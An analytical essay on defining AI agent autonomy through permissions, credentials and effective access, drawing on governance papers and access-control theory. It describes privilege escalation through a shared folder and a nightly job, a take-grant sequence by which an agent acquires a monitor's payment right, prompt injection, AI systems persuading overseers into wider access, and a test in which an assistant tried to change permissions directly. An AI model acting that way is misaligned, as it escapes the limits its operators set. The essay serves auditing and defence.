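# Permissions, affordances and resource access as measures of AI autonomy

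## Defining autonomy by what a system is allowed to do

An AI agent is a system in which a model pursues a goal over several steps by choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. One way to define an agent's autonomy is by what its operators let it do, such as change records in somebody else's system, spend money, open accounts, keep running overnight or start other programs. This definition leaves aside ability, which is how people usually judge autonomy, for example by how hard a task the agent can finish or how long it can work before it goes wrong.

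The word "agent" has no agreed meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's definition of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf" and Anthropic's description of systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". OpenAI's definition concerns delegation and Anthropic's concerns who chooses the next step, but neither specifies what the system can access, such as a bank account.

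### The parts of an agent

An office purchasing agent might read mail from suppliers, look up stock and draft orders. Its model is a trained neural network that takes in text and produces text, and cannot open a mailbox on its own. The harness is the software that runs the model in a loop, executes its tool calls and applies its settings. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024) calls this layer "scaffolding" and describes it as usually a simple piece of software that generates prompts for the model and converts the model's output into a form that outside systems accept. When the purchasing model outputs a request for the number of printer cartridges in stock, the harness runs the query, puts the answer into the next prompt, and continues the loop until the draft order is finished.

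A tool is a function that the model can call in this way. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which directly modify something outside the agent. Reading the supplier mailbox takes a perception tool, and sending a reply takes an action tool. Many tools also need a credential, which is a password, key or token that one system uses to prove to another that it may act. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive files through a dedicated Drive tool if the user enables it, through a browser tool with the user's login details, or through a code-execution tool with access tokens. Checking only whether the Drive tool is enabled therefore misses the other two routes.

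A permission is a right that someone explicitly grants, such as reading one mailbox. An affordance is an action that the system's surroundings make possible, whether or not anyone meant to grant it. The two can come apart in either direction, as Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, show with a social media site: a system may have technical access to the site and read posts there without permission to publish, or it may have permission to publish and no way of reaching the site. In the office, suppose someone installs a mail connector so that the agent can read supplier messages, and the connector also has a send function that nobody switched off. Sending mail is now an affordance, and no one ever decided to permit it. (Effective access is wider again, since it takes in whatever the agent can bring about indirectly, through other programs and people.)

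### One model in three deployments

Suppose three offices use the same purchasing agent, with the same model and instructions, and differ only in what they let it do.

| | Drafting deployment | Ordering deployment | Open-ended deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier mail | Reads one shared mailbox | Reads it and replies to known suppliers | Reads it and writes to anyone |
| Stock database | Reads | Reads, and records expected deliveries | Reads and edits |
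| Orders | Saves drafts, which a human buyer sends | Sends orders under £200 to ten listed suppliers; the buyer approves the rest | Places any order |
| Money and accounts | None | None; suppliers invoice the office | Holds a company card and opens accounts with new suppliers |
| Running | When the buyer starts it | Once each weekday morning | All the time, and can start further agents |
| Tools | Fixed functions only | Fixed functions only | The same functions, a web browser and a command line |

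All three deployments would get the same score on a reasoning test, but they would not do the same damage. If a fraudster poses as a toner supplier and asks for payment to a new account, the drafting deployment can at worst produce a bad draft, which the buyer may or may not catch. The ordering deployment can send a small order to a firm the office already deals with. The open-ended deployment can send the money before anyone reads the message. Acting only online does not limit this agent much. Toner and colleagues point out that a bot managing a store's inventory purely through the internet could still hire people on a freelancing platform or have physical goods delivered to an address.

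The proposal is to score a deployed system's autonomy by the actions its permissions and tools allow, the limits on those actions, and the point at which a person must approve them. The score does not include how well the model reasons.

### Where the idea comes from

The psychologist James J. Gibson coined "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal. In his account, an affordance depends on both the particular animal and its surroundings. A bench at an adult's knee height affords sitting to the adult, but a toddler would have to climb it.

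The word "affordance" changed meaning when it reached AI governance. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2024), written largely at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, defines available affordances as the environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world that are available to a system. Affordances in this sense lie wholly outside the system and are treated as independent of what it has learned to do. The framework uses types of capability to describe the relation between creature and surroundings that Gibson called an affordance. Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. Contextual capabilities are what it can do right now with the affordances it has. Reachable capabilities also include what it could do after acquiring further affordances within its reach.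 The paper's example is a language model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web. It could find a calculator, so the sum is reachable but not contextual. The purchasing model is absolutely capable of writing a persuasive order to a new supplier in every deployment. In the drafting deployment it is not contextually capable of sending one, and whether sending is reachable depends on how easily a buyer can be persuaded to press the button.

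Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommended that any proposal to expand the affordances available to a system should be audited. They also suggested guardrails requiring an advanced agent to ask a human before it goes online, uses financial resources, creates new instances of itself or runs code. These four actions cover most of the permissions worth measuring. The term "affordance" has since been used more broadly. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation (2025)* analyses the affordances of a company's written safety policy rather than those of an AI system.

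Stix and colleagues, also at Apollo Research, focus on access because decision-makers can restrict it today. They say a framework built on capabilities and propensities would be "intuitive and ideal", but that nobody can operate one yet. Researchers disagree about which capabilities would let an AI system escape human control, which smaller abilities make those up, and at what level any of them becomes dangerous. Stix and colleagues name two weaknesses of this approach. Restricting access makes a system less useful, so commercial pressure will push the other way, and a sufficiently advanced system might persuade people to give it more access or find its own way around the barriers.

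Permission-based definitions also interest people who want AI to remain a tool. Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argued against developing fully autonomous agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) cite that argument in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* and partly agree, writing that full autonomy is not a desirable goal unless the system's impact is wholly contained and its capabilities are limited and robustly aligned. People who hold such views need to be able to say when a product has stopped being a tool, and outsiders need to be able to check. A test for hidden goals inside a neural network would not work, at least given the state of the science Sharkey and colleagues described. They judged the methods for reading a network's internal workings inadequate for confident claims about behaviour outside the test setting. A list of permissions looks much easier to check.

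### Other meanings of autonomy

Several writers use "autonomy" for something else, and they have reasons.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. Its five levels are based on the user's role, which goes from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. An observer can only watch the logs and pull an emergency switch. The paper treats tools as part of a separate property, agency, which is the capacity to form and carry out an intention. An agent that can call only a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has low agency and high autonomy, while an agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask the user has high agency and low autonomy.

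An access measure would put the calculator agent near the bottom, which is appropriate when assessing what could go wrong, because the agent is harmless however long it runs. The user's role is the right measure for studying whether people are losing practice at arithmetic, or for deciding how to design the interface. But it can understate risk, as Feng and colleagues point out. If an agent that needs approval can earn revenue after one simple click, its risk is close to that of an agent that needs no approval.

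For Stein, a system's autonomy depends on how it is configured, while its tools define a separate quantity, the action space. The coding agent Claude Code has the same tools under its default permissions as in a mode that skips permission checks, but it is highly autonomous only in the second. An access measure counts both approval settings and tools, so it merges the two quantities. The resulting loss of information is tolerable only if the underlying record still lists approvals and tools separately.

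Kasirzadeh and Gabriel separate autonomy, the capacity to act without external direction or control, from efficacy, the ability to perceive and causally affect an environment. They rate efficacy from E.0 to E.5, based on how much an agent can change and whether its environment is simulated, mediated by humans, or physical. An agent that can only observe scores E.0 in any environment. The drafting deployment fits the human-mediated category, since it affects the world only through a human buyer. The ordering deployment is harder to classify, because it handles no physical objects but acts on the supplier's order system without a person in between. They present the scale as initial guidance that needs refinement, and the ordering deployment seems to be a case where it does. They also observe that the same underlying model can have a hugely different profile depending on its environment and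 tools, as the three deployments above are meant to show.

The measure most similar to the access measure comes from a group at ExxonMobil. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives each system a capability level from C1 to C5 and an allowed autonomy level from A1 to A5. Reviewers first assess capability, which limits how much autonomy the system can be allowed. If the risk at that limit is unacceptable, they lower the autonomy level until the risk is acceptable. If even A1 is too risky, the application goes back for redesign. One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It is rated C4, enough to run open-ended workflows unsupervised, but it works at A3, where a person supervises and approves consequential actions, because an ungoverned repair job can corrupt the data downstream. The company could move it to A2, where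 it would only recommend repairs, without reassessing its capability. A second system, for oilfield engineers, is rated C3 but stays at A2 because no one can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down the well.

An organisation sets a system's allowed level of autonomy by deciding how much accountability it will accept. In a well-run firm, that level matches the system's list of permissions, which records what the software can actually do.

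If three changes are made in turn to the drafting deployment, the definitions apply roughly as follows. These readings are inferred from each scheme, and its proposers have not stated them.

| Change | Feng and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Stein | Zheng and colleagues | Access measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a tool that sends orders; the buyer approves each one | Autonomy unchanged, agency up | Autonomy unchanged, efficacy up | Autonomy unchanged, action space larger | Allowed level rises from A2 to A3 | Up |
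| Drop approval for orders under £200 | Up | Up | Up | Still A3 if orders are reversible, otherwise A4 | Up |
| Replace the model with a stronger one | Unchanged | May rise | Autonomy unchanged, goal complexity up | Allowed level unchanged, capability may rise | Unchanged |

The last row is a problem for the access measure, because a stronger model can do more with the same mailbox and database but gets the same score.

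### What a proxy has to do

Nobody can directly measure how much an agent could bring about without needing a person's approval. Permissions are a measurable proxy for this, but the proxy can fail in several ways.

Permissions measure fairly well what a system can do directly, since an agent with no means of payment cannot itself pay. They work less well as models improve. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a dangerous system whose only contact with the world is a single terminal through which it talks to researchers. If it is capable enough, it may manipulate them into giving it internet access, so a tiny set of affordances can lead to a dangerously large set of reachable capabilities. The same permissions are therefore less reassuring for a very capable model than for a mediocre one, and the measure needs to be used alongside a capability assessment.

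A measure of autonomy has to be observable, preferably by someone other than the developer. An auditor can read records of tool lists, credentials, spending limits and approval settings without seeing the model's weights. Sharkey and colleagues note that behavioural tests can show that a system is capable of something, but cannot conclusively show that it is not. With permissions, a negative finding is at least possible, because an auditor can confirm that a drafting deployment holds no payment credential. Access to a browser or a command line undermines such findings, because the possible effects are open-ended. Zheng and colleagues recommend defining levels by externally observable behaviour and decision-making authority, because levels tied to particular benchmarks or model designs go out of date.

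Finally, the measure should be hard for a firm to satisfy only on paper. Suppose the office writes "never order more than £200 of goods" into the agent's instructions. The model may fail to follow that instruction, but if the ordering system itself rejects larger orders from the agent's account, the limit holds whatever the model produces. Approval steps can also exist only on paper. Feng and colleagues warn that users may disengage and rubber-stamp whatever the agent shows them, and an approval setting looks the same in the records whether the buyer reads each order or approves it unread.

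Feng and colleagues propose that a third party issue certificates stating the maximum autonomy level at which an agent may operate. A change to the agent's tools or environment, such as a new tool that can manipulate a database, can invalidate the certificate, and the developer must then apply for renewal. Their definition treats the tool as part of the agent's agency, but adding it can still require a new assessment of its autonomy because it changes when the agent should stop and ask.

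## From granted permissions to effective access

Judging whether a new tool requires a new certificate means knowing what the agent could already do, and most offices have no single record of that. The purchasing agent's access depends on settings in several pieces of software, often managed by different people.

### The layers of access

The outermost layer is the list of tools that the harness describes to the model, and the harness runs no others. A server that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools, often offers many tools at once, and whoever connects it gets all of them unless they filter the list.

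Each tool contains functions. The office's mail tool might have separate functions for reading, sending and deleting, so a record that the agent "has mail" is too coarse to be very useful.

When a function contacts another system, it presents a credential, whose scope is the set of operations that system will accept from the holder. If the mail credential's scope covers only reading, the mail server rejects every attempt to send, even when the send function is switched on. Switching off the send function but leaving a full-scope credential in a file the agent can read is a weaker restriction, because an agent with a command line can use that credential to contact the mail server without the mail tool.

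Without further restrictions, an agent with a command line can do whatever the account it runs under can do. Open-ended tools like this therefore need a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and programs the agent's code can touch, and network rules that limit which addresses it can contact.

The last layer is the approval settings. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, places approval checkpoints in the harness. These checkpoints catch only what passes through the harness. If the agent writes a script and another program runs it later, the harness can't pause it to ask for approval. Approval also needs proof that a person gave it. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* points out that the approval record is worthless if the agent can press its own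 approve button, and recommends a passkey tap or a biometric check for riskier requests.

Along a single route, the layers narrow one another. Several routes add up. In symbols:

direct access = (F₁ ∩ C₁ ∩ N₁) ∪ (F₂ ∩ C₂ ∩ N₂) ∪ …

F₁ is the set of actions that the first tool's functions can perform, C₁ the set that its credential covers, and N₁ the set that the sandbox and network rules allow. F₂, C₂ and N₂ are the same sets for the next tool. Approval settings split the total into actions the agent takes alone and actions that wait for a person. If the mail tool can read and send but its credential only covers reading, it contributes only reading. If the agent also has a browser in which the buyer is already logged in to webmail, the second bracket includes sending, so limiting the mail tool's credential doesn't stop the agent from sending mail.

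Vendors' controls usually cover only one category of agent. According to *AI Agents Inherit Ten Years of App Permissions. Audit First*, a blog post by the consultancy Convective, GitHub gave business customers of its Copilot coding assistant new controls in September 2026. Administrators can allow, block or require approval for shell commands, file edits and network domains, and individual users cannot loosen the rules. The rules apply to agent sessions that GitHub runs, but not to an agent that a firm builds into its own billing software.

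### Requested, granted, inherited, effective and used

People use the word "access" for at least five different things. Suppose an office installs a mail connector that asks for permission to read, send and delete mail. Those three permissions are the access requested. The administrator unticks deletion, so the access granted is reading and sending.

Inherited access comes with the identity the agent runs under. If the office builds the agent into its old stock application, the agent acts through that application's service account, which is an account for a program rather than a person. The agent can then do whatever the account can do, although nobody granted it that access. A post by Convective describes a typical case, in which a service account made for one integration now serves six, each of which widened its scope. It also cites survey data showing that only 20% of organisations have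 a formal process for revoking old API keys. Convective sells this kind of audit, so it has an interest in making the problem look large, but the mechanism is real and much older than agents. In *Paradigm Regained* (2003), Miller and Shapiro complained that a game of Solitaire needs only its window, the player's input and perhaps a saved-game file, yet runs with all of the user's authority and could go through the user's email.

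Effective access, which includes indirect effects, is usually larger than granted and inherited access combined, but it can be smaller for a particular item. Biometric Update gives the example of a user who has permission to view a dashboard but can't open it because she lacks a licence. It advises checking what the user's own account can open, since a test with a service account shows only what that account can see.

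Used access is the access recorded in the logs. It is the easiest of the five to collect but a poor guide to risk, because an agent that has never sent an unauthorised order may never have had a reason to. It is mainly useful for deciding which access to remove. Least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its task needs, suggests removing whatever the agent holds and never uses.

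### Permission and authority

The computer scientist Mark Miller and his colleagues have defined the gap between granted and effective access precisely. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, a program's permissions determine what it may do to the objects it can access directly, while its authority also covers the effects it can cause through permitted interactions with other programs. Suppose a program called Alice has permission to read a password file and a program called Bob does not. If Alice is allowed to communicate with Bob and sends it copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file, even though no system rule has been broken. Bob's authority therefore depends on both how the permissions are arranged and what Alice does. An agent's effective access is close to authority in this sense, with intermediaries that include people as well as programs.

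It follows that least privilege is ambiguous. It could mean least permission or least authority, and Miller and Shapiro think the difference is enormous.

Miller's *Robust Composition* (2006) shows how a list of permissions can miss someone who has effective access. Alice wants Bob to use an object called Carol, but she wants to be able to stop him later. She therefore gives him access to a forwarding program that passes his messages to Carol until Alice turns it off. This is good practice because it gives Bob less than full and permanent access. If a security officer then asks for everyone with permission to access Carol, the list will omit Bob, because he has permission to access only the forwarder. The officer gets a wrong answer about who can use Carol, even though no one has acted maliciously or made a mistake.

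Working out exactly what Bob will eventually be able to affect is intractable, because it depends on how every program involved behaves. Miller instead calculates a larger set that is certain to include everything Bob can affect. Bob cannot affect Carol if she is outside this set, but being in it only means that he might. The crudest method uses only the arrangement of permissions and assumes that every program will pass on whatever it can, which is safe but rules out many harmless arrangements. Accounting for the known behaviour of some programs, such as a forwarder that Alice has turned off, gives a smaller set. Miller gave these definitions in words, and *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal versions.

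### The confused deputy

Authority can also have unintended effects when one program acts for two parties. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* gives the standard example, a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there, so the operators gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was also in SYSX. Because the compiler had its licence, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

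Both pieces of code did their job correctly, but the compiler held authority from two sources, the user and the operators, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given file. Tymshare first added a system call for switching between the two. Some applications soon turned out to need more than two sources of authority, and the rules for opening a file had already grown to fourteen logical operators.

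Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, trace the fault to "ambient authority", which a program exercises without selecting it. The compiler passed a file name to the operating system, which checked whether any of the compiler's rights covered the file. (The paper uses "authority" to mean the ability to access a resource, without the contrast with permission that Miller draws elsewhere.) They favour using capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and carry the right to use it. A user who wanted debugging output would pass the compiler a capability to the output file, but could not pass one to the billing file because the user has none.

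Two Unix commands that copy a file show the difference. With `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the copying program receives two names, so it must have the user's full access to the file system to open whatever they refer to. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files and passes them to `cat`, which needs no other access, although in practice it still runs with all the user's authority. An agent's tools can follow either pattern. A function that accepts any file name from the model resembles `cp`.

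Language-model agents are easy to confuse in the way Hardy described. The purchasing agent receives the buyer's instructions and suppliers' messages as text in the same prompt. If a supplier asks for a competitor's price list in a message and the model calls the function that sends it, the harness uses the same credential it would use for a request from the buyer.

The Biometric Update article describes a test in which an enterprise assistant, built only to file access requests, tried to change permissions directly after a tester mentioned that the dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was tomorrow. No attacker was involved. The article recommends giving the agent a connection that can only check access, and keeping the credential for changing access in a separate service that acts only on recorded approvals. The application then refuses any direct attempt by the agent to change permissions,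 whatever prompted it. This limits what a confused agent can do, but it can still make mistakes with the access it has, such as requesting the wrong dashboard and having the user confirm the request without reading it.

### The access matrix and the safety question

A security officer wants to know whether an agent could ever gain a right it lacks today. Computer scientists took up this question in the 1970s for operating systems that many people shared. They started with the access matrix, a table with a row for each subject (anything that can act, such as a program) and a column for each object. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. The matrix below describes the drafting deployment. The office also has a nightly job, a program that automatically runs any script it finds in the drafts folder. The passwords in the password file give access to the suppliers' ordering portal.

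| | Supplier mailbox | Stock database | Drafts folder | Password file | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent | read | read | write | none | none |
| Nightly job | none | read, write | execute | read | connect |
| Buyer | read, write | read | read, write | none | connect |

The matrix is a snapshot, and Miller, Yee and Shapiro stress that it is incomplete without the rules for changing its cells. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) formalizes those rules. In its model, a system has a finite set of commands. Each command checks whether certain rights are present in certain cells and, if they are, carries out a fixed series of operations. The six possible operations are entering a right into a cell, deleting a right, creating or destroying a subject, and creating or destroying an object. A typical command lets the owner of a file give anyone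 else the right to read it.

A command leaks a right if it adds that right to a cell that did not already contain it. A starting matrix is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can leak that right. Owners routinely give rights away, so nearly every useful system is trivially unsafe by this definition. Harrison and colleagues therefore advise removing from the matrix any subject trusted not to pass the right on, then checking whether the others can still spread it. In the office this would mean deleting the buyer's row, which assumes that nobody can trick the buyer.

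They proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every system. The proof builds a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, out of access rights. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject that owns the next one. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject holds over itself. The machine's current state becomes another such right, held by the subject for the cell the machine is reading. Every move becomes a command that deletes some rights and enters others, and when the machine needs more tape, a command creates a new subject. The right for the final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine ever reaches its final state, so safety is undecidable too.

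Safety can be undecidable even for a single fixed system. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other, so building one in this way gives a system for which no algorithm can decide safety from every starting matrix. Safety also remains undecidable when deletion is forbidden and rights only accumulate, according to Purdue University's lecture slides *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*.

Miller and Shapiro complain that people often misread the theorem as meaning that safety can never be decided. Harrison and colleagues tried to prevent this misreading by comparing the problem to checking whether a programming language's grammar is ambiguous. No algorithm can decide this for every grammar, but people can prove that particular grammars are unambiguous, and tests exist for large and useful classes of them.

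### Cases that can be decided

Harrison and colleagues found one such class, showing that safety is decidable if every command performs a single operation. They argued that the shortest sequence of commands leading to a leak creates at most one subject and never enters the same right in the same cell twice. With g kinds of right, S subjects and O objects (counting subjects as objects), and no deletion, that sequence has at most g(S + 1)(O + 1) + 1 commands. For a small office with four kinds of right, three subjects and eight objects, the limit is 145. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, corrected the original proof, which wrongly treated deletion as irrelevant. Harrison and colleagues thought the class too restrictive, since it excludes a command as ordinary as creating a file and making its creator the owner.

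If no new subjects or objects can be created, safety is decidable for any set of commands. But the problem is then PSPACE-complete, so the time needed to solve it probably grows exponentially in the worst case. Real computers have finite memory, which makes safety decidable in principle but not necessarily practical to check.

The take-grant model makes safety much easier to decide by fixing the commands in advance. It represents a system as a graph whose arrows carry rights, including take and grant. If x has the take right over y, x can acquire any right that y holds. If x has the grant right over y, x can give y any right that x holds. Subjects can also drop rights and create as many new nodes as they like. Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, showed that safety in this model can be decided in time proportional to the size of the graph. The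 ability to create nodes therefore does not by itself make the general problem undecidable.

In the model, a right can also pass from a monitoring program to the agent it supervises, even when the agent has no rights over the monitor. Suppose the monitor can pay with the company card and has the take right over the agent, so it can take any right the agent holds. The agent can create a new node and hold both take and grant over it. The monitor takes the grant right over that node from the agent and uses it to give the node the right to pay. The agent then takes that right from the node.

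This is a worst case because the monitor must perform two of the four steps. A simple monitor that only removes rights would never perform them, but that is harder to assume of a language model that reads the agent's messages.

A list of an agent's permissions needs to be read together with the rules for changing that list. In a deployment with fixed functions, where the agent cannot grant rights or open accounts, those rules are simple, and an analyst can calculate which permissions the agent could gain. If the agent has a command line and can create users, write programs and change file permissions, there is no guarantee in general that this can be calculated, although an analyst may still be able to prove something about a particular machine.

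### A shared folder and a scheduled job

In the office matrix, the agent's declared list has three entries: read the mailbox, read the stock database, and write to the drafts folder. None of the office's procedures adds a right to the agent's row. Someone who considered only the official ways of granting access would conclude that the agent can never edit the stock database.

To capture what the nightly job makes possible, the analyst has to write its indirect effects as rules. Harrison and colleagues do something similar for indirect reading, using a command that enters a right and immediately deletes it so that the flow of information appears in the model. Three rules are enough here, and it is simplest to keep the rights they enter instead of deleting them.

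1. If X can write to a folder and another program Y executes what is in it, then X can run code as Y.
2. If X can run code as Y, then X gains every right that Y has.
3. If X can read the password file and connect to the internet, then X can place orders on the suppliers' portal.

Applying these to the agent's row, round after round, gives the following.

| Round | Rule | New entries for the agent | Total |
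|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Declared list | Read mailbox, read stock database, write to drafts folder | 3 |
| 1 | Rule 1 | Run code as the nightly job | 4 |
| 2 | Rule 2 | Write to stock database, execute files in drafts folder, read password file, connect to internet | 8 |
| 3 | Rule 3 | Place orders on the portal | 9 |
| 4 | None applies | Nothing new | 9 |

The calculation has to stop, because the rules only add entries and the number of possible entries is finite. It stops at nine entries, compared with three on the declared list. The drafting deployment was supposed to be the cautious one, in which nothing left the office until the buyer sent it. But it can in effect run code, go online and order goods, and no approval setting in the harness applies, because the nightly job carries out these actions.

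The office can also fix this without editing the agent's list. If it changes the job to run only scripts that an administrator has signed, rule 1 no longer applies and the total falls back to three. Deleting the password file removes only the last round and the entry for reading the file, so the agent can still run code and edit the stock database. For audits, it matters more that changes outside the agent can also expand its access. If somebody had set up the nightly job a week after an auditor approved the agent, its effective access would have tripled without any change to the agent, its tools or its credentials.

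The figure of nine is an upper bound on what these rules allow, like Miller's larger sets. If the function that saves drafts adds a document extension to every file name, the job would ignore the files and the true figure would be three. An analyst who knows that it does can leave out rule 1, but one who is unsure should keep the rule and accept the risk of a false alarm.

Underestimating access is worse than overestimating it. The bound depends on a complete inventory of programs, so if the analyst doesn't know about the nightly job, the calculation stops at round 0 and gives a falsely reassuring answer. Miller and Shapiro's guarantee of a reliable "no" has the same condition, since it covers only the permitted paths in the model and excludes hidden channels. For old applications, Convective advises asking each provider what a credential can reach, regardless of its intended purpose. That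 would find the portal password, but not necessarily the nightly job.

The agent can also reach suppliers through the buyer, who sends them its drafts. If the buyer no longer reads the drafts, there is a fourth rule: whatever the agent writes in the folder goes out as an order. Whether to include that rule depends on how carefully the buyer reads when busy, which access matrices don't record.

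## Write access to external systems

Everything the drafting agent gained through the nightly job came from its one write permission, and its two read permissions gave it nothing further. A change that an agent makes in a shared folder or database remains after the agent stops, and other people and programs act on it.

An agent that only reads can still do harm by giving a wrong answer or repeating something private. Microsoft's security team compares reading with acting under prompt injection, an attack that puts instructions in text the model reads, such as an incoming email. If the model only summarises mail, the attack can distort the summary, but if the model can also act, the attack can trigger an action, possibly before anyone has read anything.

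The line between read and write access is not always sharp. Fetching a web page counts as reading, but it sends a request to someone else's server, and an agent can put private data in the address it requests. "Read-only" therefore means that the agent cannot change the records it reads, but it doesn't guarantee that no data gets out.

### Grades of writing

Mail and cloud providers already divide write access into levels, for both ordinary programs and agents. Google's developer documentation for Gmail lists the scopes a program can request, most of which roughly match permissions an office might grant.

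| Grade | In the office | Nearest Gmail scope |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Saves an order for the buyer to send | Manage drafts and send email |
| Writing to a limited area | Records expected deliveries in the stock database and changes nothing else there | See and edit labels |
| Writing freely | Edits any stock record | Read, compose and send, without permanent deletion that bypasses the trash |
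| Deleting | Removes stock records for good | Everything, including that permanent deletion |
| Changing other people's access | Adds and removes users of the stock database | Manage sensitive settings, including who can manage the mailbox |

Google puts drafting and sending email in the same permission scope. An office that keeps its drafts in Gmail therefore has to give the drafting agent a credential that can also send, and must block sending somewhere else.

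Amazon Web Services' *Access levels in policy summaries* sorts permissions into five levels: list, read, tagging, write and permissions management. Creating a storage bucket, deleting one and putting a file in one all count as "write". Changing who has access falls under permissions management, which AWS advises customers to restrict or monitor regularly. An auditor who graded agents by AWS level would give the same grade to an agent that can add files and one that can delete the bucket.

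The grades also overlap. An agent allowed to edit every stock record can set every quantity to zero, which loses the same information as deleting the records unless the database keeps old versions. An agent allowed to change access rights can often give itself every other right in the table.

### The two CAISI taxonomies

In August 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, published two detailed taxonomies of agents' tools. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* draws on a workshop with about 140 experts, who suggested seven possible principles for a taxonomy, including how easily people can monitor a tool's effects and whether they can reverse them.

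One classification sorts tools by function, using the same three categories as Stein: perception, reasoning and action. Perception tools are sensors in a broad sense, including internal databases, internet search and voice. Reasoning tools cover planning, analysis (calculators, simulations) and managing resources such as memory. Action tools let an agent log in, use wallets, operate computers and physical equipment, run code, use software extensions such as calendars, phone people and interact with other agents. Stein found that action tools account for a growing share of tool use.

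This classification is useful for describing a product, but it doesn't distinguish levels of write access. It counts both a calendar connection and a code interpreter as action tools, although the damage they can do differs. It counts memory as reasoning, even though an agent that saves notes for its next run is writing something that will affect that run.

The other taxonomy grades access directly, combining three levels of permission with two kinds of environment. A trusted environment contains only material the operator controls or has cleaned, while an untrusted one includes material from strangers, as the open internet does. The table gives CAISI's published example for each cell, followed by a version of the purchasing agent that would belong there.

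| | Read only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted environment | Retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in a document collection and adds them to the prompt. *Office: answers questions about stock* | Use of one application through its screen or programming interface. *Office: records deliveries that the warehouse's own scanners report* | A coding agent in a trusted repository. *Office: edits the whole stock database but receives no outside mail* |
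| Untrusted environment | Deep research, in which an agent reads many web pages and writes a report. *Office: summarises supplier mail* | Browser use. *Office: the drafting and ordering deployments* | Computer use, in which the agent operates a whole computer. *Office: the open-ended deployment* |

The drafting and ordering deployments fall in the same cell of the table because both read a mailbox that any stranger can write to and both can change only a few things. However, one saves drafts while the other sends real orders. CAISI suggests that users of the table add finer gradations of "write", and the grades above would separate the two. A deployment's position also depends on whether the analyst enters declared or effective access. If the analyst enters effective access, the drafting deployment moves one column to the right because of the nightly job.

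### Why open-ended tools defeat the label

Labeling a tool "read" or "write" works when the tool does one thing. A command line combines four levels of access: `cat stock.csv` displays a file, `echo` with `>` and a file name writes one, `rm` deletes one, and `chmod` changes who may open one. The only safe label for the command line is the highest level it allows, so an agent that counts lines in a log gets the same label as one that manages the company's servers.

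A browser's grade depends on where its user is logged in. It can do little more than read on a weather site, but it can delete records and add users when logged in to the stock system's administration page. CAISI's classification of browser use as constrained write is therefore right only if something limits what the browser can do, such as a list of permitted sites or an account with few rights.

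Approval settings have the same problem. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code can read files without approval but needs it to edit files or run shell commands. A user can permanently turn off the prompts for a given command within a project. The documentation also explains that a rule naming only the shell tool matches every command, so one line in a settings file can cover all the grades at once. A sandbox helps, but it doesn't cover every tool. According to a University of Vermont guide, Claude Code's operating-system sandbox restricts every shell command and everything it starts, but not the built-in tool for reading files. To keep the agent away from one sensitive file, an administrator needs both a sandbox restriction and a separate rule for that tool.

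The Model Context Protocol lets tool developers attach hints, including whether a tool only reads and whether its changes are destructive. A tool without hints is assumed to be able to write and possibly destructive, which is a sensible default. But Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that hints enforce nothing, so a tool labeled read-only can still delete files. The specification therefore requires client software to distrust hints unless they come from trusted servers. GitHub has a read-only mode, which about 17% of users turn on. For an auditor, a credential that the external system accepts only for reading is much better evidence than a hint.

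### Restoring the label with a narrower tool

*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the security non-profit OWASP, gives the standard remedy of replacing open-ended tools with narrower ones. If an application writes output to a file through a tool that runs shell commands, the model can run any other command too. A tool that only writes files prevents this. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* gives app makers the same advice.

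The purchasing agent could save its drafts in three ways:

- `run_shell(command)` contains every grade.
- `write_file(path, text)` can no longer run a command itself. But the model chooses the path, so it can overwrite other files or put a script where the nightly job will run it.
- `save_draft(supplier, items)` lets the model choose a supplier from a fixed list and some quantities. Ordinary code in the tool picks the folder, adds a document extension and refuses to replace an existing file.

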